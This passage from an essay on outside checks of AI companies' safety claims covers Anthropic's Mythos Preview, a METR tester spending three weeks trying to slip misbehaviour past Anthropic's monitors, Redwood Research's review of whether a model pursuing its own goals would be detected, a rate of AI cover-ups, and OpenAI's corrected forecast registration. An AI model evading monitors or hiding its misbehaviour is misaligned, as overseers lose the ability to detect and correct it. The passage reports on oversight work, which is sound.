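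An outsider also needs access to the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners, and its August report covers an unreleased model, as Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For such models, any outside check depends on the company's cooperation. One precedent is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published with an independent review by METR. For Mythos Preview, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get misbehaviour past Anthropic's monitors. The tester found several new weaknesses, though Anthropic says none was as severe as those it already knew about.

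Such a test measures what the monitors miss, which outsiders can't learn from a published rate. Redwood Research examined Anthropic's related claim that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued its own goals. Neither the test nor Redwood's review shows how many transcripts the cover-up rate is based on. An auditor with access to the logs could count the transcripts by version far more easily than reread them.

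Registering forecasts publicly gives outsiders another partial check. OpenAI's registration on an open research site shows what the researchers predicted and when. They later disclosed that they had registered one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Before this and another correction, simulation seemed to beat the assumption of no change, though not by a statistically significant margin. After the corrections, it did slightly worse than that assumption. Outsiders can compare the registered forecasts with the published outcomes, but only OpenAI can read the conversations those outcomes come from.
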